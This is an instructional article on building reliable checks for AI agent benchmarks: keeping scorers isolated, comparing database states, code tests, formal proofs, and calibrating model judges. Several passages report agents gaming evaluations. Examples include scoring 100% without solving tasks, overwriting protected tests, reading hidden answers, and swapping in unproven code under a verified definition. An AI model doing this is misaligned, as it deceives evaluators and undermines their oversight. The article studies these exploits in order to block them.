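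Chuang and colleagues report over 90% agreement between people and their model judges, but agreement was lower on the question that matters most for scoring, which is whether the agent achieved the goal. Two experts labelled 50 conversations, and both agreed with the judge on this question in 82.7% of them. No whole number of conversations out of 50 gives 82.7%, so the sample or the calculation must differ slightly from the description. Agreement was 94.7% on whether a simulated tool had invented something, and the same for simulated customers. The three figures average 90.7%, which may be the source of the "over 90%" claim. This measure also falls whenever the two experts disagree with each other, so the judge may not be at fault in every case of disagreement.

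The researchers separately checked the tracker on 50 state changes, each just after a tool call. At least two of three annotators judged the inferred state correct in 92% of cases. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%.

Replacing the original GPT-5 judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the scores of all five agents in the comparison by 5 to 12 points but did not change their ranking. Chuang and colleagues therefore have a good case for using inferred states to compare agents during development, but a weaker case for using them to estimate how often an agent succeeds.

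### Keeping the agent away from the scorer

The agent must not be able to alter the check or read the expected answers. Otherwise, it may pass without doing the task. In 2026, a Berkeley team built an agent that scored 100% on six of eight major benchmarks without solving a single task, as Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) sets out rules for preventing this. The scoring code should run outside the agent's container, and the agent should never be able to open the reference answers. The tester should copy the agent's results out of the container before inspecting them. If the agent and the scorer have to share a machine, operating system permissions should keep the agent from changing the scorer's files. In the kettle shop, the agent would have only the shop's tools, while the scorer would use its own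 database account and keep the expected rows somewhere else.

Inspect lets scorers run commands inside the agent's container, which is convenient but relies on programs that the agent may have changed. If a check needs to run software, for instance to see whether the agent repaired it, the tester can copy the agent's files into a fresh container and run the check there. The agent's processes should have stopped before the copying starts, since one left running in the background could still change the files.

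Benchmarks need to enforce the isolation they intend. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) tests how well coding agents manage their memory over several sessions. An audit of its first run showed that agents could read files outside their assigned folder, including the hidden answers, so the developers discarded the results. They moved the agents into containers that don't hold the answers. If the isolation is unavailable, the software now records an isolation failure instead of running the agent without it.

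The developers also tested the barrier by planting a file that neither the agent nor the model judge should be able to read. Both failed to reach it but could still do their jobs. However, the barrier covers only files. The container needs a network connection so that the agent can use its language model. The instructions forbid any other use of the network, but nothing in the container enforces that.

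## Writing the check as a program

Once the tester has reliable snapshots from before and after a run, an ordinary program can use them to judge the run. The program can compare the final state with a stored correct state, test a list of conditions, or work out what changed and decide whether each change was allowed. These designs tend to make different mistakes, as two runs in the kettle shop show.

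Suppose the refunds table has a note column where the agent gives a reason. In one run, the agent does everything correctly but writes "Kettle sent back" where the stored correct run has "Customer returned kettle". The shop doesn't care how agents word the note, so this run succeeded. In a second run, the agent uses the stored wording and gets the refund right, but also changes the mug's status from "delivered" to "cancelled". The customer wanted to keep the mug, so this run failed.

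### The refund check in three forms

In the code below, `start` is the snapshot taken after the reset and `final` is the one taken after the agent stopped. None of the checks reads the messages table, because deciding whether a reply is truthful is a separate job.

An equality check builds a reference end state by carrying out a correct solution on a fresh copy of the starting database. It then compares every row:

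```
expected = copy of start
on expected, run:
    return_item(order 1042, kettle)
    refund(order 1042, kettle, $40, card 4417,
           note "Customer returned kettle")

pass if final.orders  = expected.orders
    and final.refunds = expected.refunds
```

A list of required conditions looks only at the rows that matter to the request. It takes the price from the starting snapshot:

```
kettle  = row for order 1042, kettle in final.orders
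refunds = all rows for order 1042, kettle in final.refunds

pass if kettle.status = "returned"
    and refunds has exactly one row
    and its amount = price of the kettle in start.orders
    and its card   = 4417
```

A before-and-after check starts by computing the differences between the snapshots. A row that appears only in the later snapshot is an addition, one that appears only in the earlier snapshot is a deletion, and one that appears in both with different contents is an update. The program then sorts these changes:

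```
changes = difference between start and final

required:   kettle's status goes from "delivered" to "returned"
            one new refund row: order 1042, kettle, $40, card 4417
permitted:  any text in the note of that new row
forbidden:  every other change

pass if changes include everything required
    and nothing forbidden
```

| Run | Equality | Required conditions | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
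| Correct refund, different note | Fail (wrong) | Pass | Pass |
| Correct refund, mug also cancelled | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Fail |

The equality check rejects a good run because it requires the note to match exactly, like every other field. The list of conditions accepts a bad run because none of its conditions covers the mug. The before-and-after check scores both runs correctly, but only because the designer had already decided that the note may vary.

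### Tasks with one correct end state

τ-bench uses equality. Yao and colleagues require the final database to be identical to a single correct one, so a stray change anywhere in it fails the run. (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, describe τ-bench as ignoring changes to unrelated records, but that doesn't fit the published rule.)

This strict check is fair only if each task has exactly one correct outcome, so much of the effort goes into writing the tasks. Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction for the simulated customer, then repeatedly ran an agent, read the transcript and tightened the wording until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and examined those the agent rarely or never passed. The SABER audit still later found tasks with more than one reasonable answer.

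τ²-bench makes its reference end states by replaying the correct actions, as *SpeechGym* (2026) explains. Replay works when the tools are deterministic, meaning that the same call on the same data always has the same effect. If the kettle shop gave each refund a random reference number, two identical runs would end in different states, and a plain equality check would fail practically every agent.

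OpenApps also tests for equality. Ullrich and colleagues store the contents of all six apps as text files, and a task is complete only when the whole state matches the target. They rejected checking for one expected change because an agent could make that change and also do something harmful, such as buying a flight and sending the customer's card details to a third party. Comparing the whole state catches this only if the state includes the outgoing message. Their fifteen main tasks are simple, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, which leaves little room for other valid end states.

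OpenApps can make this comparison after any step. If a match at any step counts, an agent can pass without realising that it has finished. Checking only after the agent stops is stricter, because it also fails an agent that reaches the correct state and then spoils it.

Thinkingbox scores its 507 business tasks by testing whether the final database equals the correct one. The scorer compares fingerprints of the two and, if they differ, lists the fields and rows that don't match. Li and colleagues made this workable by leaving out tasks with several defensible resolutions. That removes one source of false fails, but the scores therefore don't cover work in which a clerk could properly offer either a replacement or a refund.

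For 477 of the tasks, the verdict depends only on the database. An agent that makes the right change and then describes it wrongly to the customer still passes. Li and colleagues accept this because a model judge might give different verdicts on the same reply. They use a judge for only 30 tasks, where the database doesn't record something essential, such as whether the agent avoided revealing a hotel's confidential classification. These runs must pass both the database check and the judge's review of the reply.

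In one small experiment, the second judgement rarely changed the verdict. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, ran four GPT models on 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, seven of which had written requirements for the conversation. In 252 runs of those seven tasks, the database passed and the conversation failed 10 times, or 4%. Cao and colleagues found faults in a far larger share of τ-bench passes, but they looked for any breach of policy or false statement, while Hsu and Lu's judge considered only the task author's written requirements.

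The mix of checks can also change between versions of a benchmark. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes two releases of τ²-bench. In October 2025, the retail score combined database equality with a search for required text. In March 2026, 112 of the 114 retail tasks were set to combine database equality with a model judge's assessment of written statements, though only 40 tasks had any such statements. The new release also changed the correct actions or the customer's instructions in some tasks but kept their old identifiers. Retail scores from the two releases are therefore not comparable, even for tasks with the same identifier.

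### What a list of conditions leaves out

All 114 telecom tasks in τ²-bench check conditions on the final state, such as whether the customer's phone has mobile data switched on, instead of testing for equality. Twenty of the tasks also require particular actions. Checking conditions suits a repair because the customer mainly wants the phone to work.

A list of required conditions can't catch changes it doesn't mention. Li and colleagues analysed 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and found an unintended extra record or effect in 43.3% of them. A list would still have failed many of these runs, because the error categories overlap, and 77.6% of all the failures involved a wrong value and 25.4% lacked something required. But agents make stray changes often enough that a scorer should check for them.

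Designers can close some gaps by making the conditions more exact. The refund check above requires exactly one refund row because "at least one" would pass an agent that refunded $40 twice. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) looks for this kind of gap. In AppWorld, the researchers replay a correct run with one call repeated and see whether the benchmark's checks still pass it.

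They also read counters that go up whenever a write adds, changes or removes a row. An app may reject or ignore a repeated call, in which case a pass could be the right verdict. The counters showed no extra write in 33 of the passing replays. The researchers classed those passes as unconfirmed, because the counters record how many rows changed but not whether the values are right.

A condition can also be too loose about the values it does examine. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes a run that looked correct to the user, where the only error was the type of a stored field. The kettle agent would make a similar mistake if it stored the refund as the text "40" instead of the number 40. The two look the same on a screen, but a program that adds up the day's refunds might skip the text or crash. A check that converts both values to text before comparing them would miss the error.

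Adding one rule that forbids every change not on the list is simpler than adding conditions until they cover every other row in the shop. With that rule, the check compares the shop's state before and after the agent's run.

### Deciding which changes to allow

Agent-Diff uses this rule for 224 tasks in working copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file-storage service Box and the project tracker Linear. For each required change, Pysklo and colleagues specify the kind (addition, deletion or update), the table, the values that certain fields must have, and the number of such changes expected. The run fails if the snapshots differ in any other way, except in fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update.

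The check is now only as accurate as its lists. If the shop automatically adds a row to an accounts table for each refund and the designer forgets to permit that row, the check will fail every correct run. Replaying a correct solution would expose this mistake quickly. A permission that is too broad is harder to notice. Permitting any text in the note allows "Kettle sent back", but also allows a note containing another customer's address. The program could search the note for names and addresses from other customers' records, but it couldn't easily check whether the reason given was true.

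A check that compares changes can still pass a run with stray ones unless it forbids them. *AgentSkiller* (2026) compares the agent's changes with those of a correct solution, partly so that randomly generated identifiers don't cause false fails. The agent's changes must include the necessary ones, but the agent may also take other valid steps. A run that also cancelled the mug would include all the necessary changes, so a separate check of the agent's tool calls would have to catch the cancellation.

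The snapshots also need to cover more than the obvious tables. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) measured damage by comparing permissions, settings and rules for how long to keep data, as well as the data itself. An agent could give itself extra privileges and still leave every order and refund intact. Before the study began, the researchers deliberately damaged each type of database and confirmed that the comparison detected the damage. They also had to define damage separately for each task, because one task required the agent to alter some of the records they had planted to reveal unwanted changes.

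For most tasks that change a database, a before-and-after check seems the best default, because it makes the designer state what may vary and fails any other change. An equality check is less work when the tools are deterministic and the task has only one correct result.

### Three requirements for comparing states

Zhu and colleagues give three requirements for checks that compare states:

- The check should cover all acceptable end states. If agents have to attack a website, for example, it should recognise every outcome that counts as a successful attack.
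- It should include state that should not change, such as files that the agent had no reason to touch.
- Success should be hard to reach by chance, for instance because the target involves several variables or dependencies between them.

An equality check can meet the first requirement by storing several reference end states, but the number needed grows quickly. A task with five independent choices, each with two acceptable answers, has 32 correct end states, and a free-text note has too many acceptable versions to store. A list of conditions handles this variety easily, but it fails the second requirement unless it also checks everything that should stay the same.

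An agent's chance of passing by luck depends more on the task than on the form of the check. If the task is to change a setting that has only two values, an agent that presses the switch without reading the request will pass. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) introduced UI-TAU Bench, which makes guessing much harder. On average, its requests leave out nearly five of the values that the final action needs, and the agent has to look them up or ask the customer. A run passes only if it produces exactly the reference state, so one wrong guess fails the run.

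### When the product is code

Comparing files with a reference doesn't work for code, because two programs can behave identically without sharing a line, or differ by one character that breaks one of them. The scorer has to run the program, and success depends on how it behaves on every input, including inputs nobody has tried.

In SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave models real problem reports from public Python projects, along with the code from before the projects' developers fixed each problem. The developers had also written tests for their fixes. The researchers ran these tests on the code before and after each fix to identify the tests that went from failing to passing and those that passed both times. A model succeeds only if its code passes all the tests in both groups.

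Suppose the kettle shop's refund function ignores discounts, so a customer who paid $36 for a $40 kettle gets $40 back. One test checks that this refund is $36, which fails now and must pass after the agent's change. Another checks that a full-price $12 mug is refunded at $12, which already works and must not break. Without the mug test, an agent could pass the check by taking $4 off every refund.

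The two groups resemble the required and forbidden changes in a database check. But a snapshot can include every row in the shop, while tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. This function passes both:

```
refund(item):
    if item is a kettle: return $36
    otherwise:           return the item's list price
```

It is wrong for every discounted mug and for every kettle sold at another price. A program can pass any finite set of tests the same way, by storing the right answer for each tested input and doing anything with the rest. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, which would take around 10²² years to test at a billion per second.

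An honest fix that overlooks one case can pass in the same way. Zhu and colleagues cite audits that found SWE-bench fixes passing the tests without solving the problem. They recommend checking the tests by hand and measuring their quality, for instance by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. High coverage helps but proves little on its own. The faulty function above passes the kettle and mug tests even though they run every line of it.

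Another approach, *fuzz testing*, generates many inputs automatically and compares the program's outputs with those of a correct program. If a program is right on all 3,000 random inputs, a tester can be 95% confident that it is wrong on less than about 0.1% of inputs drawn in the same way. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of input.

KernelBench, the test of code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its random inputs but always used the same dimensions and memory layout, so code that worked only for that arrangement could pass. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs that another team had published and found that KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. Those programs came from a system that searched for faster code. Such a search may favour programs that skip work the tests don't check, so the error could be smaller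 for code written in other ways.

The test inputs must also produce different outputs. The common operation relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Testing a relu program on a million random negative numbers reveals almost nothing, because a program that always returns 0 would pass every test.

### Proof instead of tests

A proof can cover every input at once. The designer writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do, and the agent supplies a program and a proof that it meets the specification. Software such as Lean then checks every step of the proof. Hoare wanted something similar in 1969, but here an AI agent writes the proof.

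*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind built from 43 software projects, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. In one example, about a bank, creating an account that doesn't exist yet must give it a balance of 0, for every account number and every ledger. A proof covers all of these cases, whereas a test would try only a few accounts.

If the task is to deliver a program together with a proof, this check gives no false passes or false fails relative to the specification, provided the proof checker works correctly. If the task is only to write a correct program, false fails are still possible, because an agent may write a program that meets the specification but be unable to prove that it does. Such proofs are difficult at this scale. The best of the four configurations Ye and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved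 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects.

The grader also has to check that the agent proved the right thing. Lean accepts placeholders for unfinished steps and lets people add their own assumptions, so the grader lists the assumptions behind each proof and normally allows only three standard ones. It also copies the agent's work into a fresh version of the project so that the agent can't weaken a specification. SWE-Lancer, an older programming benchmark, lacked this protection. It kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite them without the password. An agent that replaced them with a test of whether 1 equals 1 would score 100%.

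During Vero's development, an agent found another way around the proof. The task was to calculate the length of the shortest route through a network. For the proof, the agent defined its function as the smallest length of any route, which is correct by definition but gives no method of calculating it. The agent then used a feature of Lean to substitute an ordinary route-finding program whenever the code ran. The proof didn't apply to that program, but its outputs matched the reference on all 20,440 networks that the researchers generated, so comparing outputs would not have exposed the switch. The grader now rejects code that uses this feature.

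### When the specification is wrong

A specification can contain mistakes. If it requires something impossible, every agent will fail and appear to lack skill. Ye and colleagues therefore let agents prove that a specification is faulty. An agent can show that the reference program violates a specification, that no program could satisfy it, or that a program could satisfy each of several specifications alone but not all of them together. Lean also checks these proofs.

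One contradiction involved Base64, a way of writing data as plain text that uses "=" to fill space at the end. One specification required the program to accept "=" as padding, while another required it to reject all characters with codes between those of "9" and "A", which include "=". People had reviewed both specifications without noticing the conflict. GPT-5.5 proved that no program could satisfy both, and the researchers made an exception for "=".

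The audit found 38 faulty specifications in nine of the 43 projects, and Ye and colleagues repaired them before running the main evaluation. Mistranslated definitions caused 18 of the faults, 16 of them in one project. Another 17 specifications lacked a necessary condition. For instance, three required an operation on two strings of bits to preserve the length of the first, which is impossible when the second is shorter.

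Repairs can also be wrong. Four other specifications in the same project failed for extremely long strings, and the researchers' first correction failed for even longer ones. A second auditing agent caught the error. The researchers then proved that the reference program satisfied all seven repaired specifications in the project, which is stronger evidence than finding that the old counterexamples no longer worked.

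Two agents carried out the audit. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 faults and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 30, with 25 in common. If they had searched independently, that overlap would suggest a total of about 40 faults of the kinds they could detect (33 × 30 ÷ 25), leaving one or two undiscovered. But both agents probably found the easier faults, so the real number could be higher.

The audit can reveal specifications that are too strict, but not ones that are too loose. Suppose the kettle shop's only specification is that a refund must never exceed the price paid. A function that always sets the refund to zero satisfies it, and an agent looking for a contradiction won't find one. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They reviewed every specification by hand and compared those they had translated from other formal languages with the originals.

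Something similar happened in one of Vero's projects, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference program uses an efficient method that is hard to reason about. Three of the four configurations instead wrote a program that tries every possible assignment, and proved that it met all 19 specifications. With 20 workers and 20 jobs, it would have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments to try. Ye and colleagues say the program would be unusable in production, but it passes because no specification covers speed.

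## Using a model judge where no program can check

A designer can add a speed limit to a specification, but other requirements are much harder to turn into code. Suppose somebody asks an agent to find a studio flat to rent and explain its choice. The agent saves a short report, so the scorer can see the whole final state. A program can add up the costs in the report, but it can't tell whether the explanation would help the person choose.

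A stored correct answer wouldn't help either, because many flats could be good choices and the listings change every week. Testers usually give this kind of decision to a model judge, which is cheaper than a person but adds its own false passes and false fails.

### Splitting a request into criteria

A model judge asked whether a whole report is good has too much to decide at once. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead splits each request into separate criteria, 7.6 on average, before any agent starts. Its 77 tasks include comparing products and planning trips on the live web, and at least three people must agree on the criteria for each task. In one task, the agent recommends one to three studio flats from public listings.

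| What must be true | How the scorer checks it |
|---|---|
| The monthly cost and the cash needed to move in are correct and within the user's limits | A program recalculates them |
| The rent and availability date match the property's own listing | A model compares each claim with the page the agent cited |
| The recommendation helps the user weigh the options | A model judge compares it with written descriptions of good and bad work |

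Programs can also check whether two files agree or whether a required field is missing. The judge scores each part of the work from 1 to 5, and a run passes if the weighted average is at least 85% and no part scores below 3.

The program's findings go to the judge as evidence and cannot fail a run by themselves. Huang and colleagues chose this because an isolated problem, such as a cited page that won't load, may hardly matter. That is reasonable for a broken link, but a flat over the user's budget might also pass if the judge gives the program's warning too little weight. A designer who wants the budget to be a strict limit should let the program fail the run.

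Some criteria cover needs that the user never states, and these are harder to defend when the need is less obvious. In one task, a user who plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it to holidaymakers asks for a quick check of the market. The criteria require the agent to find out whether local rules allow such rentals. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property had to be eligible but didn't look up the rules. This requirement comes close to breaking Anthropic's rule against grading agents on things the task leaves unclear, but two property advisers would probably agree on it, since the purchase makes no sense if the rentals are illegal.

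Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks. To test the judge, two people scored 72 parts of the agents' work. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (κ of 0.628 against 0.642). It did worse than people at deciding whether a web page supported a claim, with 0.709 against 0.810.

Splitting the work also made the verdicts more consistent. When Huang and colleagues judged 50 saved runs five times each, a run's score typically varied by 1.4 percentage points with the work split, compared with 4.5 for a judge with one general prompt. The date of judging had a larger effect. Judging the same outputs 30 days later lowered the average score from 69.0% to 61.4%, because the pages they cited had changed. Testers should therefore judge every agent's work the same length of time after its run.

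### Reading the transcript or opening the files

A judge can read the transcript or inspect the environment directly. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 155 tasks and 516 runs with known verdicts. The tasks involve web research, files and databases, and office documents. For the file, database and document tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, then gave the judge tools to examine it.

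They measured the judges by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge passes (*a* in the earlier formula).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, but it should be compared with a baseline. If half the runs succeeded, a judge that passes every run has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

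Shi and colleagues tested only two judges both with and without tools. Tools raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a gain of 0.13 for each. GPT-5-mini gained 0.31 on PowerPoint tasks but only 0.02 on database tasks, probably because a database transcript already contains query results, while the look of a slide is hard to infer from a list of clicks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without tools, so a stronger model can make up for not seeing the environment.

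Dücker and colleagues found a smaller gap on their investment-banking criteria. A judge that read only the transcript was wrong on 11.1% of them, and their own judge, Gandalf, which opens the agent's files, was wrong on 9.2%. Opening the files barely helped with visual presentation, where the error rates were 17.0% and 16.1%. On a second set of tasks, such as sending messages and managing calendars, the overall error rate was 7.6% for the transcript-only judge and 5.3% for Gandalf.

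A third judge worked from extracted text and a list of changed files. It was wrong on 10.3% of the banking criteria but 21.8% of the personal tasks, where success often depended on whether a tool had sent a message or created an event. Transcripts record those tool calls, which may be why the judge that read them did much better.

A judge with tools could also alter the work it is judging. Gandalf therefore starts after the agent has finished, uses a temporary copy of the files and has no permission to change the originals.

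### A judge that works from screenshots

Testers can't open the database behind somebody else's website, so a judge of web tasks often has only screenshots and a list of actions. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a judge for this situation, the Universal Verifier. It works in five stages:

1. A model writes criteria from the task alone. In early versions, one call both wrote and applied the criteria, and the model tailored them to what the agent had done.
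2. A model rates each screenshot's relevance to each criterion and keeps the best few per criterion.
3. The judge scores the criteria from the agent's text, then again with the screenshots, which override the agent's claims.
4. A separate pass looks for side effects, such as an unrequested item in a shopping basket.
5. The judge decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The judge reports separately on how well the agent worked and whether it succeeded. An agent that meets a login page it can't get past, and says so, can get full marks for its work and still fail the task. Judging a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes 65 model calls.

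Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their judge's improvement in agreement with people to better criteria. One task was to find a concert in Nashville and songs by its performers. An early version of the criteria also required ticket prices and web links, which nobody had requested, so a good run scored 5 points out of 9 and was marked as a failure.

The researchers compared their judge with two older ones, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, on 140 runs that their own experts had labelled.

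| Judge | Model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

Giving the older judges a newer model mostly replaced false passes with false fails. The Universal Verifier almost eliminated false passes but still rejected a third of the successes, so it would give an agent that actually succeeded in half its runs a score of only about 35%. This judge works well for choosing training runs, where a false pass does more harm than a false fail, but its raw pass rate is a poor estimate of how often an agent succeeds.

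Rosset and colleagues also say that their judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. On a second set of 106 runs, whether this holds depends on which labels are used. Outside annotators labelled the runs without seeing the judge's verdict, then saw it and could change their labels. The judge's agreement with the later labels was κ = 0.58. Its agreement with the original labels was 0.39, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.57.

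Of the 34 verdicts that annotators changed, 33 moved towards the judge's. Some changes corrected real mistakes. One annotator had passed an agent that was looking for the cheapest suitable Porsche, then realised that a cheaper one was visible in the search results. In other cases, annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. Showing them the relevant screenshots without the judge's verdict would help distinguish corrections from deference.

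If annotators miss such things, older sets of labels probably contain similar mistakes. Researchers test judges on *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of 1,302 runs labelled by human experts. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 of the runs labelled as successes, and the expert rejected eight. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. The estimate is rough because it rests on one expert and 30 runs, and the true share of wrong success labels could plausibly be between 12% and 46%.

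### Separating claims from evidence

Model judges can also rely too much on an agent's own reasoning. *AgentRewardBench* describes an agent that misidentified an item on a shop's page and opened the wrong product. The judge accepted the agent's reasoning and marked the run as successful.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by labelling each piece of evidence. A file, a database record or a screenshot taken after an action counts as "attested". The agent's closing message is only "asserted", so the judge can use it to decide where to look but not to establish that a criterion holds.

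After the agent stops, VeriCUA finds out which applications are present and where they store their data, and then writes its criteria. In the kettle shop, it would find the refunds table before working out how to check for a refund. It runs the checks one at a time, using each result to choose the next. One lasting piece of attested evidence is enough to mark a criterion as met, but marking it as unmet takes two separate checks. If there isn't enough evidence for either verdict, VeriCUA can abstain.

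In one test, an agent asked to record a single video on a phone recorded three and reported success. VeriCUA found all three in the phone's media store, while a judge given only the final screenshot passed the run. On a set of Android tasks, letting VeriCUA read stored data as well as the screen raised the share of runs it could decide from 45% to 82%, with no additional false passes.

Sun and colleagues also ran VeriCUA on 361 runs from OSWorld, the desktop test. It passed 28 of the 201 runs that the official scorer had failed, an apparent false-pass rate of 13.9%. But they report that the official scorer was wrong about roughly 18 of those 28. If so, VeriCUA passed only about 10 of 183 real failures, or 5%. They don't explain how they checked those runs, so the corrected rate is provisional.

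In a separate audit of 814 recorded runs, VeriCUA contradicted the official label 81 times. A different model, which was shown neither verdict, agreed with VeriCUA on 51 of these and with the label on 20, and was inconclusive on 10. Two models can make the same mistake, so this is better evidence that some labels are wrong than of how many are wrong. The audit also misses every run that VeriCUA and the official scorer both got wrong, because it examined only disagreements.

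Using a better model can work better than exploration. On 1,019 recordings, VeriCUA with Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human labels 87.2% of the time, without being able to inspect the live environment. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with them 89.7% of the time using a single call per recording.

### How far to trust judges

In the UK AI Security Institute's standard for new tests, Black and colleagues ask developers to use models only to compare an agent's answer with a known correct one. They discourage other uses, such as numerical ratings, because of known problems with accuracy and bias. EverydayBench's scores from 1 to 5 are ratings of this kind.

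Some evidence supports using model judges cautiously. In *WebChoreArena* (2025), a model judge that only matched answers agreed with people on 70 of 72 verdicts, and both disagreements involved a shortened product name. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a model judge with hand-written programs on 120 completed desktop tasks, using the same checklist for both. The programs matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the judge matched it on 95. The judge had to work from screenshots, while the programs could read the applications' data.

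A model judge can make mistakes even when it only has to match an answer to a reference. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's judge accepted a wrong answer to a question about a 63-minute journey, as well as the empty replies described earlier. *Judging the Judges* (2024) tested older models as judges by giving them "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to every question. Llama-2 70B marked many of these replies correct, although it agreed fairly well with people on ordinary answers. Measuring agreement on ordinary answers can't reveal this fault, because few of them are so empty. A program can reject blank replies before they reach the judge.

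Other researchers trust strict programs less. *Surfer 2* (2025) replaced WebArena's text matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges, because exact matching fails some correct answers and text searches pass some wrong ones. The change is reasonable, but the developers made it while scoring their own agent, and five copies of one model will share many mistakes. Shi and colleagues checked every run on OSWorld's office tasks by hand, because the benchmark's programs compare files with a stored correct version and can mislabel unusual cases.

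*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) offers limited evidence that the choice between a program and a model judge hardly matters on tasks with definite answers. It reports that its programs and a GPT-5.1 judge agreed on 99.87% of the runs collected for training, but 757 of those 768 runs had succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would have agreed almost 99% of the time.

The institute's rule is a good default for tasks with a known answer, but it would prevent testing whether an agent can recommend a flat. Designers can avoid that problem by choosing a scoring method for each criterion. A program should check any fact it can read directly, and a model judge should handle only what remains. The designer then has to find out how often the judge is wrong.

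### Calibrating a judge

Inspect Evals recommends starting with 50 to 100 human labels and using them to learn how the judge's scores relate to people's. Suppose a judge rates 1,000 of the kettle agent's replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and people label a random 100 of them as acceptable or not.

| Judge's score | All replies | Labelled replies | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 60 | 54 |
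| 4 | 300 | 30 | 18 |
| 1 to 3 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

A designer who counts every 4 and 5 as a pass would report a pass rate of 90%, with a 95% interval of about 88% to 92%. That interval accounts for chance in which replies were in the test, but not for the judge's scores being too high. According to the labels, 90% of the 5s are acceptable, 60% of the 4s and 10% of the rest. Applying those rates to all 1,000 replies gives 540 + 180 + 10 = 730 acceptable replies, or 73%, with an interval of roughly 66% to 80%.

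The 100 labels alone would also have given 73%, with an interval of about 64% to 82%, so the judge adds only a little precision here. It would add more if its scores separated good replies from bad ones more cleanly. The Inspect Evals tool fits a curve on which the estimate never falls as the judge's score rises. If the interval is too wide to tell two agents apart, more labels will narrow it.

The labels should include replies from every agent in the comparison. An agent that writes polished but false replies might get many 5s from the judge that people would reject, and a curve fitted to a clumsier agent's replies would overrate it.

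A small sample can also make a judge look as if it never accepts bad outputs. In *D3-Gym* (2026), one of the researchers labelled 52 outputs, and the judge agreed on 48. In the other four, the judge rejected an output the researcher had accepted. The published rates imply that the researcher rejected 21 outputs and that the judge rejected all of them too. A judge that accepts 13% of bad outputs would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 21.

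### When the labels are wrong

More labels reduce random error, but they don't correct mistakes that annotators make consistently. Suppose annotators mislabel a tenth of all runs because a tidy report hides a missing step. A judge that is always right will agree with them on 90% of runs, while one that makes the same mistakes will agree on all of them, so a designer who selects for agreement will choose the worse judge. Calibrating the better judge to these labels would shift its accurate scores towards the annotators' mistakes.

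Labeling errors in AgentRewardBench could make a judge look too strict. If 27% of its success labels are wrong, as in the sample of 30, a perfect judge would appear to reject 27% of successes. Wrong labels may also explain some of the Universal Verifier's apparent false fails, although Rosset and colleagues measured those against different labels.

Better labels take more work per run. Dücker and colleagues had two investment bankers judge every criterion independently, and the bankers agreed on 92.1%. A senior reviewer then settled the disagreements and corrected other labels where necessary. A reviewer doing this should open the agent's files before reading the judge's explanation, and also check some runs on which everybody agreed, to catch mistakes that everybody made.

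## Testing the scorer on known successes and failures

Human labels show how a scorer handles runs that agents have already produced. A tester can also construct outcomes on purpose, before any agent attempts the task, and see whether the scorer gives each one the right verdict. This works for programs and model judges alike, and it takes four kinds of case:

- a *reference solution*, which is a known correct way of doing the task
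- a second correct solution, which differs from the reference wherever the designer has decided that outcomes may vary
- a *do-nothing agent*, which stops without taking any action
- several *near-misses*, each wrong in one respect and otherwise correct

An ideal scorer passes every successful run and fails every other run. The two correct solutions test whether the scorer passes successes, while the do-nothing agent and the near-misses test whether it fails everything else.

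### Seven cases for the refund

| Case | What the agent leaves behind | Correct verdict | Half tested | Faulty scorer it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Kettle returned, one $40 refund to card 4417, truthful reply | Pass | If | One that rejects everything |
| Second correct solution | The same, but with a different note and a differently worded reply | Pass | If | One that compares free text word for word |
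| Do-nothing agent | The starting state | Fail | Only if | One that only looks for damage |
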